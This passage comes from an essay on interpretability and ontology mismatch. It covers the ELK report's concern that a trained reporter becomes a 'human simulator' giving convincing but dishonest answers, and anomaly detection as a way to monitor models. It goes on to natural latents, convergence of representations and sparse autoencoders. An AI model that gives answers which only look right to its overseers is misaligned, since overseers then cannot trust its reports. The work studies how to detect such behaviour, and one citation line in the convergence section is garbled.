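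Messy mismatches weaken most of the defences above. If the AI represents the world as atoms, a researcher at least knows what a correct translation into human concepts would look like. In a messy mismatch, there may be no short rule for identifying a "diamond" in the AI's terms, so penalising complexity could favour the human simulator, and nobody would know which candidate rules to take seriously.

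The evidence for such mismatches was thin. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that researchers recognised some structures inside large language models but failed to recognise many others. They thought it plausible that the models work in unfamiliar ways, but also that nobody had studied them enough. They described some of the thinking models might do as "quite alien", in the loose sense that it may have no short explanation. If work on natural latents is right that different learners tend to settle on the same concepts, messy mismatches should be less common than Christiano and colleagues feared.

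Mismatch also makes it unclear what honesty means. The report assumes that each node in the human net corresponds to some function of the predictor's nodes, but acknowledges that it has no precise account of why such functions should exist. Friedl and colleagues ask, without answering, what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's own model of the world.

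### Two directions of translation

A person doing ontology identification has a question and looks for the answer in the model, while an analyst doing discovery has found something in the model, such as a feature nobody can explain, and does not yet know what question it answers.

Christiano and colleagues give an example in which an AI represents flu as the effect of viruses, while its overseers think flu comes from miasma, or bad air. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and the overseers ask the AI whether there was miasma. If the guests had flu, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to answer yes, because something real makes flu cases cluster and "miasma" is the overseers' word for it. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, the answer should be no. These answers would let the overseers tell an outbreak from a poisoning, but they would still believe in miasma.

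An analyst working in the other direction would start with the AI's concept of a virus. Perhaps some feature is active for the party and for a shared cup, but not for a foul-smelling drain where everyone nearby stays healthy. Nobody has asked about viruses, and the familiar label "miasma" almost fits the feature.

The report deliberately leaves out this second task. It covers what it calls *narrow elicitation*, which means getting answers to questions that already make sense to people, where the right answer would be clear to anyone who understood what was happening. It excludes "explaining novel concepts" and accepts that important events may happen that people have "no way to ask about". If the cause of such an event lies outside human understanding, the report treats it as satisfactory for an AI to attribute the event to chance or to something beyond its questioners' understanding.

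Some of the report's difficulties apply in both directions, including the problem that several correspondences can fit the same data. An analyst who asks an AI assistant to explain a strange feature, and rewards explanations that sound right, is training something like a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues also warn interpretability researchers that when the true correspondence is complicated, a reporter can easily "make up" the structure that researchers hope to find. Their idea of changing the predictor suggests a partial check. If an explanation would seem just as convincing after someone scrambled the network, it probably did not come from the network.

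The report's main reason for hope applies less well here. Suppose aliens simulating our universe gave us their code and a program that turned it into video of us walking about. Understanding the code through ordinary science might take tens of thousands of years. But Christiano and colleagues suggest that if people could examine the code as it ran, they might work out in a few years how it corresponds to everyday life, and the right correspondence might then be obvious. They don't consider this a solution, because they want to be able to say how people would recognise the right correspondence.

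People could recognise that correspondence because they know what walking and talking look like and can see whether a proposed match fits. An analyst with an unnamed concept has nothing familiar to match it to, and would need some other sign of success, such as people making better predictions once they started using the concept.

The discovery of new concepts also lacks easy cases for training a reporter. People can label thousands of videos in which the diamond is plainly safe or plainly gone, but they could not have labelled even easy cases of viruses before someone had the concept of a virus.

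Discovery is easier in another respect, because it can use far more resources. Developers may do without a reporter for the vault if it requires many more resources than the AI it reports on. But biologists could reasonably spend ten years studying one network if it contained something as important as germ theory. Training can also take fewer resources than science, which defeats AI-assisted science as a way to protect the diamond but is one of the best reasons to want microscope AI.

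### Enough for safety, but not for a microscope

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. People would need to know whether they were really safe and healthy or only appeared to be, a question they can already ask, but they would not need to understand everything an AI did. The AI would not have to give correct answers in borderline cases, because if it ever became unclear whether people were alive and well, something would already have gone wrong.

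Harder questions would be left for later, since some, such as whether an unfamiliar form of life matters morally, might require concepts that nobody has yet. The report suggests that each person judge only the near future, such as the next 24 hours, and choose which future version of themselves, or which other person, to trust with later decisions. Whoever they choose would pick a successor in the same way. After many steps, the people choosing might understand questions that nobody understands today, and the AI would act on its predictions of their judgments.

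Christiano and colleagues state several assumptions that the plan depends on. An AI must be able to keep people safe fairly easily while it pursues complicated plans, and people must be content with an AI that mostly waits for them to work out what they want. Small errors in choosing successors could also add up. The authors answer that people already run this risk whenever they make decisions that affect who they will become. That is a fair reply to the worry about small errors, but it means the plan only postpones the need for new concepts, which later generations would still have to acquire somehow.

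Researchers who study an AI model to gain new knowledge cannot postpone the problem of concepts that humans lack, because finding such concepts is part of their purpose. If they asked a disease model why certain patients recovered, and the answer was chance or something beyond human understanding, they would learn only where to look.

Narrow elicitation would still be very useful to scientists. From an honest reporter attached to a good biological model, they could learn whether a given compound damages the liver, which would be new knowledge in familiar words. A program could ask it millions of such questions. The believers in miasma could ask who would fall ill after sharing a cup or sitting by a drain, and might eventually work out the idea of contagion from the answers. But they would have to develop that concept themselves, much as they would with data from any other instrument. Narrow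 elicitation would not require the reporter to point out that "miasma" was a poor concept.

### The Center's later work

In 2021 Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for proposed solutions, which drew 197 entries and paid out $274,000, but none solved the problem.

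By late 2022 the Center was trying an approach that avoids translating concepts. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes starting with many cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is there. Researchers would explain, in terms of the network's weights, why the predictor outputs a diamond in those cases. For a new case, they would check whether the same explanation applied. If a robber swapped the diamond for a perfect copy between two frames, the video would look normal, but the usual explanation, that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms, would fail.

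This could protect a diamond without anyone finding the predictor's version of "diamond". As an aid to discovery, it would flag cases where something unusual was happening, but people would still have to find out what it was.

The Alignment Research Center has since moved further from the original question. Its posts from 2025 and 2026 are mostly about estimating and explaining what networks do, and do not treat ontology identification as a separate problem. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one of the Center's researchers describes a plan to estimate from a network's weights how often it would behave catastrophically, and then train it until the estimate is low enough. He reports that anomaly detection is "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Other researchers still regard the original problem as open. Anthropic,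 for instance, lists eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives the current programme about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes the Center's researchers obsolete. The programme assumes that everything a network does has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. Computers would use these explanations, and people might not be able to read them.

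In the discussion under the post, a reader asked whether such an explanation of a chess program would contain the rules of chess. The Center replied that the explanation might let someone extract the rules if they had a precise question whose answer was the rules, but that it would "definitely not" let anyone explain them to a person. It would also never reveal in words that a program had stopped trying to win, although someone who asked how likely the program was to win would get a lower probability.

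## The view that models and people arrive at the same concepts

Ontology mismatch would be a smaller problem if models and people usually arrived at the same concepts. The vault's predictor would then very likely have something that corresponds to "diamond", and someone using a model as a microscope would mostly find ideas that already have names. The best-known version of this view is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the researcher John Wentworth has done the most to develop. Under this hypothesis, very different learners tend to end up with the same concepts because the world itself favours them.

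Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, offer some everyday evidence for this view. A baby can learn a new word from a handful of examples, even though those examples fit countless possible meanings, so the baby must have narrowed down the candidates before hearing the word. Wentworth and Lorell also point to recognisable concepts inside neural networks and to engineers' success in merging separately trained networks. This evidence is not decisive, because babies and adults have the same kind of brain, and researchers have found recognisable concepts in networks mostly by looking for them.

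### Natural latents

A latent is a variable that a learner infers instead of observing directly, such as the temperature of a gas. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one learner, Alice, can be sure that her latent is translatable into the latents of another learner, Bob. Both observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is *natural* over those parts if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Given Λ, the two parts are independent: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). For anyone who knows Λ, seeing one part gives no further help in predicting the other.
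- **Redundancy.** Each part alone nearly determines Λ: H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε. Here H is the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits, and ε is a small number.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions for two well-separated chunks of the gas. Measuring either chunk reveals the temperature (redundancy), and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk give no further information about the molecules in the other (mediation). Many latents fail at least one condition. For example, the heights of two sisters are related through their parents' genes, but neither height comes close to revealing those genes, so the genes roughly satisfy mediation but clearly violate redundancy.

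The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each has a latent that satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is also redundant, it is a function of Bob's, so anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out hers. X₁ and X₂ are independent once Bob's latent is known, so his latent must contain any information they share. That includes the value of Alice's latent, because either X₁ or X₂ alone reveals it.

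Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent is a function of his in both cases only if X₁ alone determines it and X₂ alone does too, which is the redundancy condition.

If the conditions hold only approximately, the translation is also approximate. The uncertainty about one latent given the other is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a biased coin. Suppose Bob thinks about the coin in terms of its bias, while Carol thinks only about which side comes up more often. Carol starts with no idea of the bias, so she treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000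 flips.

The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias. The winning side is almost redundant, because the two batches disagree only if the coin is nearly fair. A batch of 1,000 flips gives the bias to within roughly 1/√1,000, or about 0.03. The second batch therefore leaves real doubt about which side won the first only when the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53, which is 6% of the possible values. Within that interval the doubt is up to 1 bit, so the average should be about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058.

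The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about which side won, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows nothing about the coin. Bob's concept therefore contains nearly all of Carol's. The reverse isn't true, since knowing that heads won doesn't distinguish a bias of 0.6 from one of 0.9. Carol's concept fails the mediation condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that Bob's can be recovered from it.

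### What the theorem assumes

The assumption of equal predictions matters most here. If a model can predict how a protein folds and biologists can't, the assumption fails, and the theorem doesn't apply to whatever the model uses to make those predictions. It can still apply where people and the model predict equally well, as they might for a diamond on a quiet night. The theorem therefore gives us more reason to expect that we can find familiar concepts in a model than that we can understand its new ones.

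Both learners' latents must also account for everything that connects the two parts. The believers in miasma fail this test because, even given that the air was bad, one guest's illness would still help to predict the illness of another who shared the same cup. So a virus could be a natural latent without being a function of anything in their ontology.

Even if all the assumptions hold, there may be no natural latent to translate. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from each part separately and accounts for the whole relationship between the parts. "A function of" can also mean an extremely complicated function, which was the trouble with penalising complex reporters. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents trying to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

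The theorem concerns whether translation is possible, so the claim that learners converge needs a further argument. Wentworth and Lorell briefly offer an intuitive one. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts, so a system with limited capacity to pass on information should tend to represent it. It is also the largest variable that every part reveals, so a system that has to cope with missing or unreliable inputs should tend to track it. Whether real networks do this has to be tested empirically.

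### Tests of convergence between models

Most of the experiments compare models with each other. In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or something else. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis and tested it on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others with the most similar activations in a vision model. They did the same for its caption in a language model, then counted how many of the ten captions belonged to the ten pictures. Language models that were better at predicting text had more matches with the vision model.

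The overlap was far above chance but small. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one commonly used pair of models, which means they shared a bit more than one neighbour in ten. Random neighbours would score about 0.01.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that part of the reported trend came from how researchers measured it. Networks with more activations per layer look more similar by chance on many measures. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, repeated the whole analysis, and counted only similarity above that baseline.

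This weakened the evidence for convergence in overall structure. The correlation between a model's language ability and CKA, a standard measure of overall similarity, fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while its correlation with neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that models increasingly agree on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart they are.

Koepke and colleagues then tested whether the agreement between vision and language models depends on the size of the collection used to compare them. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. Given a photo of a car and a much larger collection, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the vision-language score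 for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between text and images was stable only when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, so that loose matches, such as any other car, still counted as near. They also found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend when ability is measured by a reasoning benchmark.

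Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree largely because they require different degrees of agreement. An item's ten nearest neighbours among 15 million are much closer to it than its ten nearest among 1,024, so at least part of the collapse reflects the finer scale. They also trace part of the earlier negative result to the correction, which can remove a real trend when researchers apply it to the best of many layer pairs. When they compared a fixed middle layer or the last layer instead, overall similarity still tended to rise with the size of the language model. They conclude that convergence in overall structure is an open question.

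That seems right about overall structure. But people have long had names for categories like cars and dogs, so any unnamed concept in a model more likely concerns differences within such categories, where vision and language models agree least.

Similarity also needs a better baseline than zero. *Convergence Without Understanding*, from *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026)

A comparison of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters includes untrained networks with random parameters. Their average similarity on CKA was 0.864, while that of trained networks was only 0.612. Some of the similarity between models therefore comes from their common design, not from anything they learned about the world. Gröger and colleagues found that measures like CKA are inflated in wide networks, so both numbers may be too high.

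### Agreement on what people cannot see

Even if models agreed perfectly with each other, they might still disagree with people. An adversarial example is an input, usually a picture, that has been changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier get it wrong. Other classifiers, trained separately, often misclassify the same picture.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that people cannot see but that help predict what a picture shows. They argued that different networks learn the same patterns, which would explain why the same changes to a picture can fool all of them.

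To test this, they altered photographs so slightly that a dog, for example, still looked like a dog to people but a classifier took it for a cat. They labelled the picture "cat" and did the same throughout the training set, so the labels looked wrong to people. A new classifier trained only on these pictures still recognised ordinary cats much better than chance. It must have learned from the faint patterns, since nothing else in the pictures matched the labels.

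Such patterns are a good example of something that many models use and people don't, but it is less clear that they are alien in the strict sense. People may lack the ability to see them more than the ability to understand them. Nobody can sort pictures by these patterns with the naked eye, but people can't see the ultraviolet markings on flowers either, and botanists understand those well.

### Neurons with one main job

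Another line of evidence comes from individual neurons, the units whose outputs make up a layer's activations. Researchers had mostly given up on interpreting them, because one neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

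In October 2026 Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure.

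Many of the functions that seemed unrelated turned out to be connected. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata treats the 90% figure as a rough guide because it depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing.

The essay also bears on Olah's explanation for the dip in his curve, which was that small models lack capacity. Cammarata trained modified versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable, though the smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. These results suggest that network design and poor tools explain the dip better than lack of capacity does, but they are not evidence about the curve's final fall.

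Anthropic published a related result in November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it added the word "John" in both cases.

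### What "understandable" means for a neuron

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, counts a neuron as interpretable if a short description predicts what it does. A concept can pass that test without having a name. Nobody had a word for "iy, diy and do it yourself", but anyone can understand the phrase. The results are therefore evidence against teachable and alien concepts, at least in single neurons. They are compatible with any number of unlabelled concepts, so they do not show that neurons match concepts people already had.

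The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the descriptions fit. A judge model given only a neuron's description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text. A nearly right description, such as "violated expectation" for some narrower pattern, could do well on that test. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate strong activations word by word. When Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron with its simulation, they recovered 73% of the performance that any substitute could have restored. The missing 27% may reflect mere imprecision, or a difference between a neuron's concept and its human description.

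The tools may also favour concepts that have names. Shone and Dunlap interpreted neurons' outputs with a technique called the J-lens, which gives its results as words. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), the J-lens finds concepts that a model is poised to put into words, and a much larger volume of processing lies outside these. The technique is therefore poorly suited to detecting any contribution a neuron makes to something that has no word.

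People may also understand each neuron without understanding what the neurons do together, just as someone can know every word on a page of a physics textbook and still not follow the argument. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost as good as before. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An analyst with a correct description of every neuron would therefore have to combine more descriptions as models grew. The study doesn't test the 90% estimate, which the same group plans to check separately.

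### Human concepts in chess programs

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have human concepts only because the text is full of them. The same may be true of models trained on photographs and captions, since people chose what to photograph and what to mention. AlphaZero is the best reply to this objection because it never saw a human game.

In 2022, McGrath and colleagues found familiar chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations. They mapped when and where each one appeared by fitting probes to different layers at different stages of training. Litman recounts in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) that the "bishop pair", which means still having both bishops, was clearest very late in training and in the middle to late layers. Human players had long had a name for the bishop pair, and AlphaZero arrived at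 the same concept from the rules and its own games, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts.

But the probes tested only for human concepts, so the result doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people also have. Other researchers later found concepts in the same network that don't appear in human games. Chess also makes shared concepts unusually likely, because people and programs get the same information from the board, the rules already divide it into pieces and squares, and people have studied the game for centuries. A biologist and a model trained on protein sequences have much less in common.

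Lomasov and colleagues studied a chess network that seems to be evidence against the view that models and people arrive at the same concepts. The network has 270 million parameters in 18 layers and plays without searching ahead. They probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 for six human concepts, such as a knight outpost, a secure advanced square for a knight. Their best method's accuracy was usually about 80–85% in layers 2 and 5 and fell to 50–65% by layer 15.

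They also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting back row, so memorised openings are no use. Strong players labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. The results below are for the best method, with probes trained on standard chess.

| Concept | Accuracy on standard chess | Accuracy on Chess960 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 6.8 |
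| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 8.8 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 4.3 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 11.2 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 7.1 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 11.1 |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the fall as 10–20% and conclude that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract concepts. But the falls they report across their three methods range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, and only four of the eighteen are above 10. The probes also learned only from standard positions, so part of the fall may occur because the probes, rather than the network's concepts, fail to carry over to other positions.

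The fading in deeper layers is more interesting, but it also has an ordinary explanation. The early layers are close to the raw board, where a pawn's position is easy to read. The last layers only have to produce a move, and can discard information the network no longer needs. A network that discards human concepts after using them would show the same drop in accuracy as one that replaces them with concepts people don't have.

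Human concepts also don't always fade with depth. In AlphaZero, the concept of the bishop pair was clearest in the middle to late layers. Litman studied Maia-3, a chess network with an adjustable skill setting, by removing parts of it in turn and measuring the effect on its moves. As Litman raised the setting from weak to strong, the calculation behind knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, moved deeper by almost 0.9 of a layer in an eight-layer network. At stronger settings, then, the network relied more on deeper layers for a tactic that every club player can name. But Maia-3 learned by imitating human games, so it is weaker evidence than AlphaZero about what a program would arrive at by itself.

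## The view that unsupervised methods can find concepts without labels

Even if models have many concepts that people lack, researchers may be able to find them with unsupervised methods, which look for structure in a model's activations without labelled examples. The leading example is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to express each list of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

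### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input from a restricted internal representation. In a sparse autoencoder, the restriction is that only a few features can be active at once. This is based on the idea that any one sentence in a library involves only a few of the huge number of concepts the library covers.

Let x be the list of activations for some input. The dictionary contains M directions, d₁ to d_M, and M is often larger than the number of activations. The autoencoder gives each direction a strength z, which is zero or positive, and adds up the results:

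x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

Training adjusts the dictionary and the rule for choosing strengths, over a very large number of inputs, to reduce this quantity:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the rewritten ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. A common variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths.

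In a toy example, a layer has two activations and the dictionary has three directions: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). An input produces x = (1.24, 1.6), and λ is 0.1. Here are three ways to rewrite x.

| Rewriting | Result | Reconstruction error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 d₁ + 1.6 d₂ | (1.24, 1.6) | 0 | 0.284 | 0.284 |
| 2 d₃ + 0.04 d₁ | (1.24, 1.6) | 0 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
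| 2 d₃ | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.0016 | 0.2 | 0.2016 |

The last option has the lowest loss of the three, although it is the only one that doesn't reproduce x exactly. The penalty is lower for one strong feature than for two, and dropping the faint contribution from d₁ reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. If that contribution came from a concept nobody had noticed, the last option would lose it.

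This procedure uses no labels, and neither term of the loss depends on whether a direction has a name. An autoencoder could therefore learn a direction for a concept that no person has. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the loss would be just as low if people could make no sense of any of the directions.

### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

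Sparse autoencoders have done badly in several large tests. Peng and colleagues describe one with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that read an autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers that read the model's activations directly, even when training examples were scarce or mislabelled. In another test, four simpler methods beat the autoencoder at detecting 500 concepts. Prompting also worked better than autoencoders at making a model talk about a chosen concept. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made autoencoders a lower priority.

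Peng and colleagues reply that in all these tests the researcher supplies the concept. An autoencoder loses some information when it rewrites the activations, so a classifier that reads the rewritten version starts at a disadvantage. However, the simpler methods are poorly suited to listing concepts that nobody asked about, and Peng and colleagues think autoencoders do this well.

Their main example is hypothesis generation, from earlier work by Movva and others. The researchers start with texts that each have a measured outcome, such as headlines and the engagement they received. They train an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines and select the features that best predict engagement. A language model then writes a phrase for each feature, which gives hypotheses of the form "headlines that contain X receive more engagement". This method produced more statistically significant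 hypotheses than prompting a language model, sorting the texts into topics, or skipping the autoencoder. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

Other results follow the same pattern. Before a language model began the line of verse after one ending in "grab it", researchers found active features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it", which suggests that the model was planning its rhyme. In data on which chatbot answers people prefer, autoencoders revealed that people often chose toxic answers and often rejected ones that stressed environmental sustainability.

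The comparison between the two kinds of task is not quite even. Detecting basketball players has right answers, so every mistake counts against an autoencoder, whereas a list of hypotheses can be useful even if many of them are wrong. Peng and colleagues would probably accept this, since part of their argument is that mistakes matter less in discovery. Once an analyst has a phrase, somebody can label the headlines with it directly and check whether the hypothesis holds, without the autoencoder's features.

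These results are good evidence that autoencoders can find concepts an analyst had not thought of. But the procedure outputs English phrases and checks them by applying them to more texts, so it could not have identified a concept that no phrase captures.

### The shape of a concept

An autoencoder can only learn features of certain shapes. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows what several popular designs assume about how a model arranges its concepts. In two of them, ReLU and JumpReLU, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose one activation rises from 0 for ice-cold water to 1 for boiling water, and the model has a concept "lukewarm" for values between 0.4 and 0.5. Such a feature can pick out everything above 0.4 or everything below 0.5, but not only the values between them.

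TopK autoencoders allow more flexible boundaries because their features compete to be active. But they use the same number of features for every input, which suits concepts that all take up the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues tested these designs on artificial data and real activations, and found that each missed concepts that did not fit its assumptions. They also built a design called SpaDE to handle both problems, and it found concepts the others had missed.

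In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts that a model arranges along curves. The language model Llama 3.1 8B, for example, represents the days of the week in a loop. The researchers trained five designs of autoencoder on the model's activations and found that all of them split these curves across many overlapping features. For calendar years, some features responded to the final digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. An analyst who saw only a feature for years ending in 7 would be unlikely to guess that the model represents years along a timeline. An unfamiliar concept could likewise be split across dozens of features that are hard to interpret.

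Defenders respond by putting the fragments back together. Bhalla and colleagues searched for groups of features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. Without using labels, they recovered the curves for temperature, colour and political bias. They also found one they had not known about, which tracks how imprecise or uncertain a measurement is in scientific text. They regard regrouping as a workaround, because many features belong partly to several groups.

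The curve for uncertainty is a real unsupervised discovery, although the people who found it could describe it in a few words. Having to assume a concept's shape is also much less restrictive than needing labels for it, since an unnamed concept may well have an ordinary shape. But nobody knows in advance which shapes to allow for.

### Choosing which features to read

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained autoencoders with as many as 131,072 features. Spending five minutes on each feature would take more than five years of full-time work, so in practice people read a small selection. If they select features that look interesting, they will tend to choose ones that resemble ideas they already have.

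In hypothesis generation, the analyst instead selects features using a measured outcome, such as engagement. The analyst can rank features by how well they predict engagement without knowing what any of them means. This addresses the worry about familiar ideas well, but some features may predict engagement only by chance. If 131,072 features had nothing to do with engagement, about 6,500 would still pass a test that lets through 5% of chance results, so the analyst has to check those that pass on new data.

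Somebody also has to choose the outcome. This is easy in medicine, where recovery is an obvious choice. But a feature that matters only for an outcome nobody has thought to measure will go unexamined.

### How automatic naming filters out the unnamed

There are too many features to name by hand, so researchers usually have a language model name them. The language model reads some texts in which a feature is strongly active and some in which it is not, then writes a phrase describing what the first group has in common. To score the phrase, researchers have a language model use it to sort other texts, then measure how well the sorting matches the feature's actual activity.

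Suppose they test two features on 40 more texts, and each feature is active in 20 of them. For the first feature, the label "Byzantine Empire" gives the right answer for 39 texts, or 97.5%. For the second, the best label anyone can find, "violated expectation", gives the right answer for 27, or 67.5%. Guessing would get about half right. A project that keeps only features above 80% would discard the second.

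The second feature could get the same low score for any of three reasons. It may be noise, in which case the low score is deserved. It may be a fragment of a curve, in which case no label for it alone would make much sense. Or it may be a concept that has no short description, which is what a search for unnamed concepts is meant to find.

A high score can also mislead. According to Šekrst and Geld, the OpenAI researchers who first automated this procedure acknowledged that it cannot distinguish a label for what a feature does from a label for something that merely tends to accompany it.

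Peng and colleagues can answer that testing a phrase against the data exposes a bad label. But a failed test is evidence against the phrase, and the feature may still correspond to something real. A natural extension would be to compare how well the feature and its label predict an outcome, such as which patients recover. If the feature predicts it much more accurately, the label has left something out. The analyst would then have a reason to keep a badly named feature, but still wouldn't know what the feature represents.

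### Whether the features are really there

Two autoencoders can learn different features even if they differ only in the random numbers used to start training. That makes it hard to treat a strange feature as a discovery about the model. Bhalla and colleagues offer an innocent explanation for some of these differences, which is that there are many equally good ways to divide a curve into pieces, just as two atlases can divide the same coastline into different pages.

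Peng, Kleinberg and Garg defend this view more fully. They assume that a model builds each representation from a few "atomic" features, drawn from a fixed set. They prove that, under certain conditions, a small autoencoder will recover the most common atomic features, and larger ones will recover these as well as rarer ones.

To test this, they trained autoencoders of many sizes on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers. They counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. In autoencoders with 4,096 features, about 70% of the features had a match in every larger autoencoder. When they trained autoencoders on different collections of text, 26–59% of features matched. No more than 15% matched with principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most.

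So a large share of features are not accidents of one training run. However, the proof's guarantee is much weaker for rare concepts. An autoencoder is guaranteed to recover an atom only if the atom's frequency is at least some constant times the combined frequency of all the atoms the autoencoder has no room for. Suppose 50,000 atoms are left over and each occurs in one text in a million. Their combined frequency is 5%, so the guarantee covers only atoms that occur in at least that constant times 5% of texts.

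In simulations, autoencoders recovered many more atoms than the proof guarantees. But in the experiments, common features were the most likely to persist. People have probably named most common concepts, so unnamed concepts are more likely to be rare. An analyst who discarded unstable features to be safe might discard many of the unnamed ones.

A stable feature may still have nothing to do with what the model learned. A network with random parameters has learned nothing, but it still turns different words into different activations, so an autoencoder could find a "rabbit" feature there simply because the word "rabbit" was in the input. As Joshi and colleagues warn, automatic descriptions can score well even when the underlying structure is random. Before crediting a model with a concept, an analyst should therefore train the same kind of autoencoder on an untrained copy of the model and check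 whether the feature appears there too.

This hardly matters for hypothesis generation, because a pattern in headlines that holds up on new data is real wherever the idea came from. But it matters a great deal for microscope AI, which aims to find out what the model learned during training, and a feature that an untrained copy also has can't be something the model learned.

### Models with room for unknown concepts

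Another approach is to build a model with a separate place for concepts that nobody has listed. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. The team first used an automatic system to label its training text with more than 33,000 concepts. Just before the model chooses its words, it splits its activity into three parts:

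activity = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

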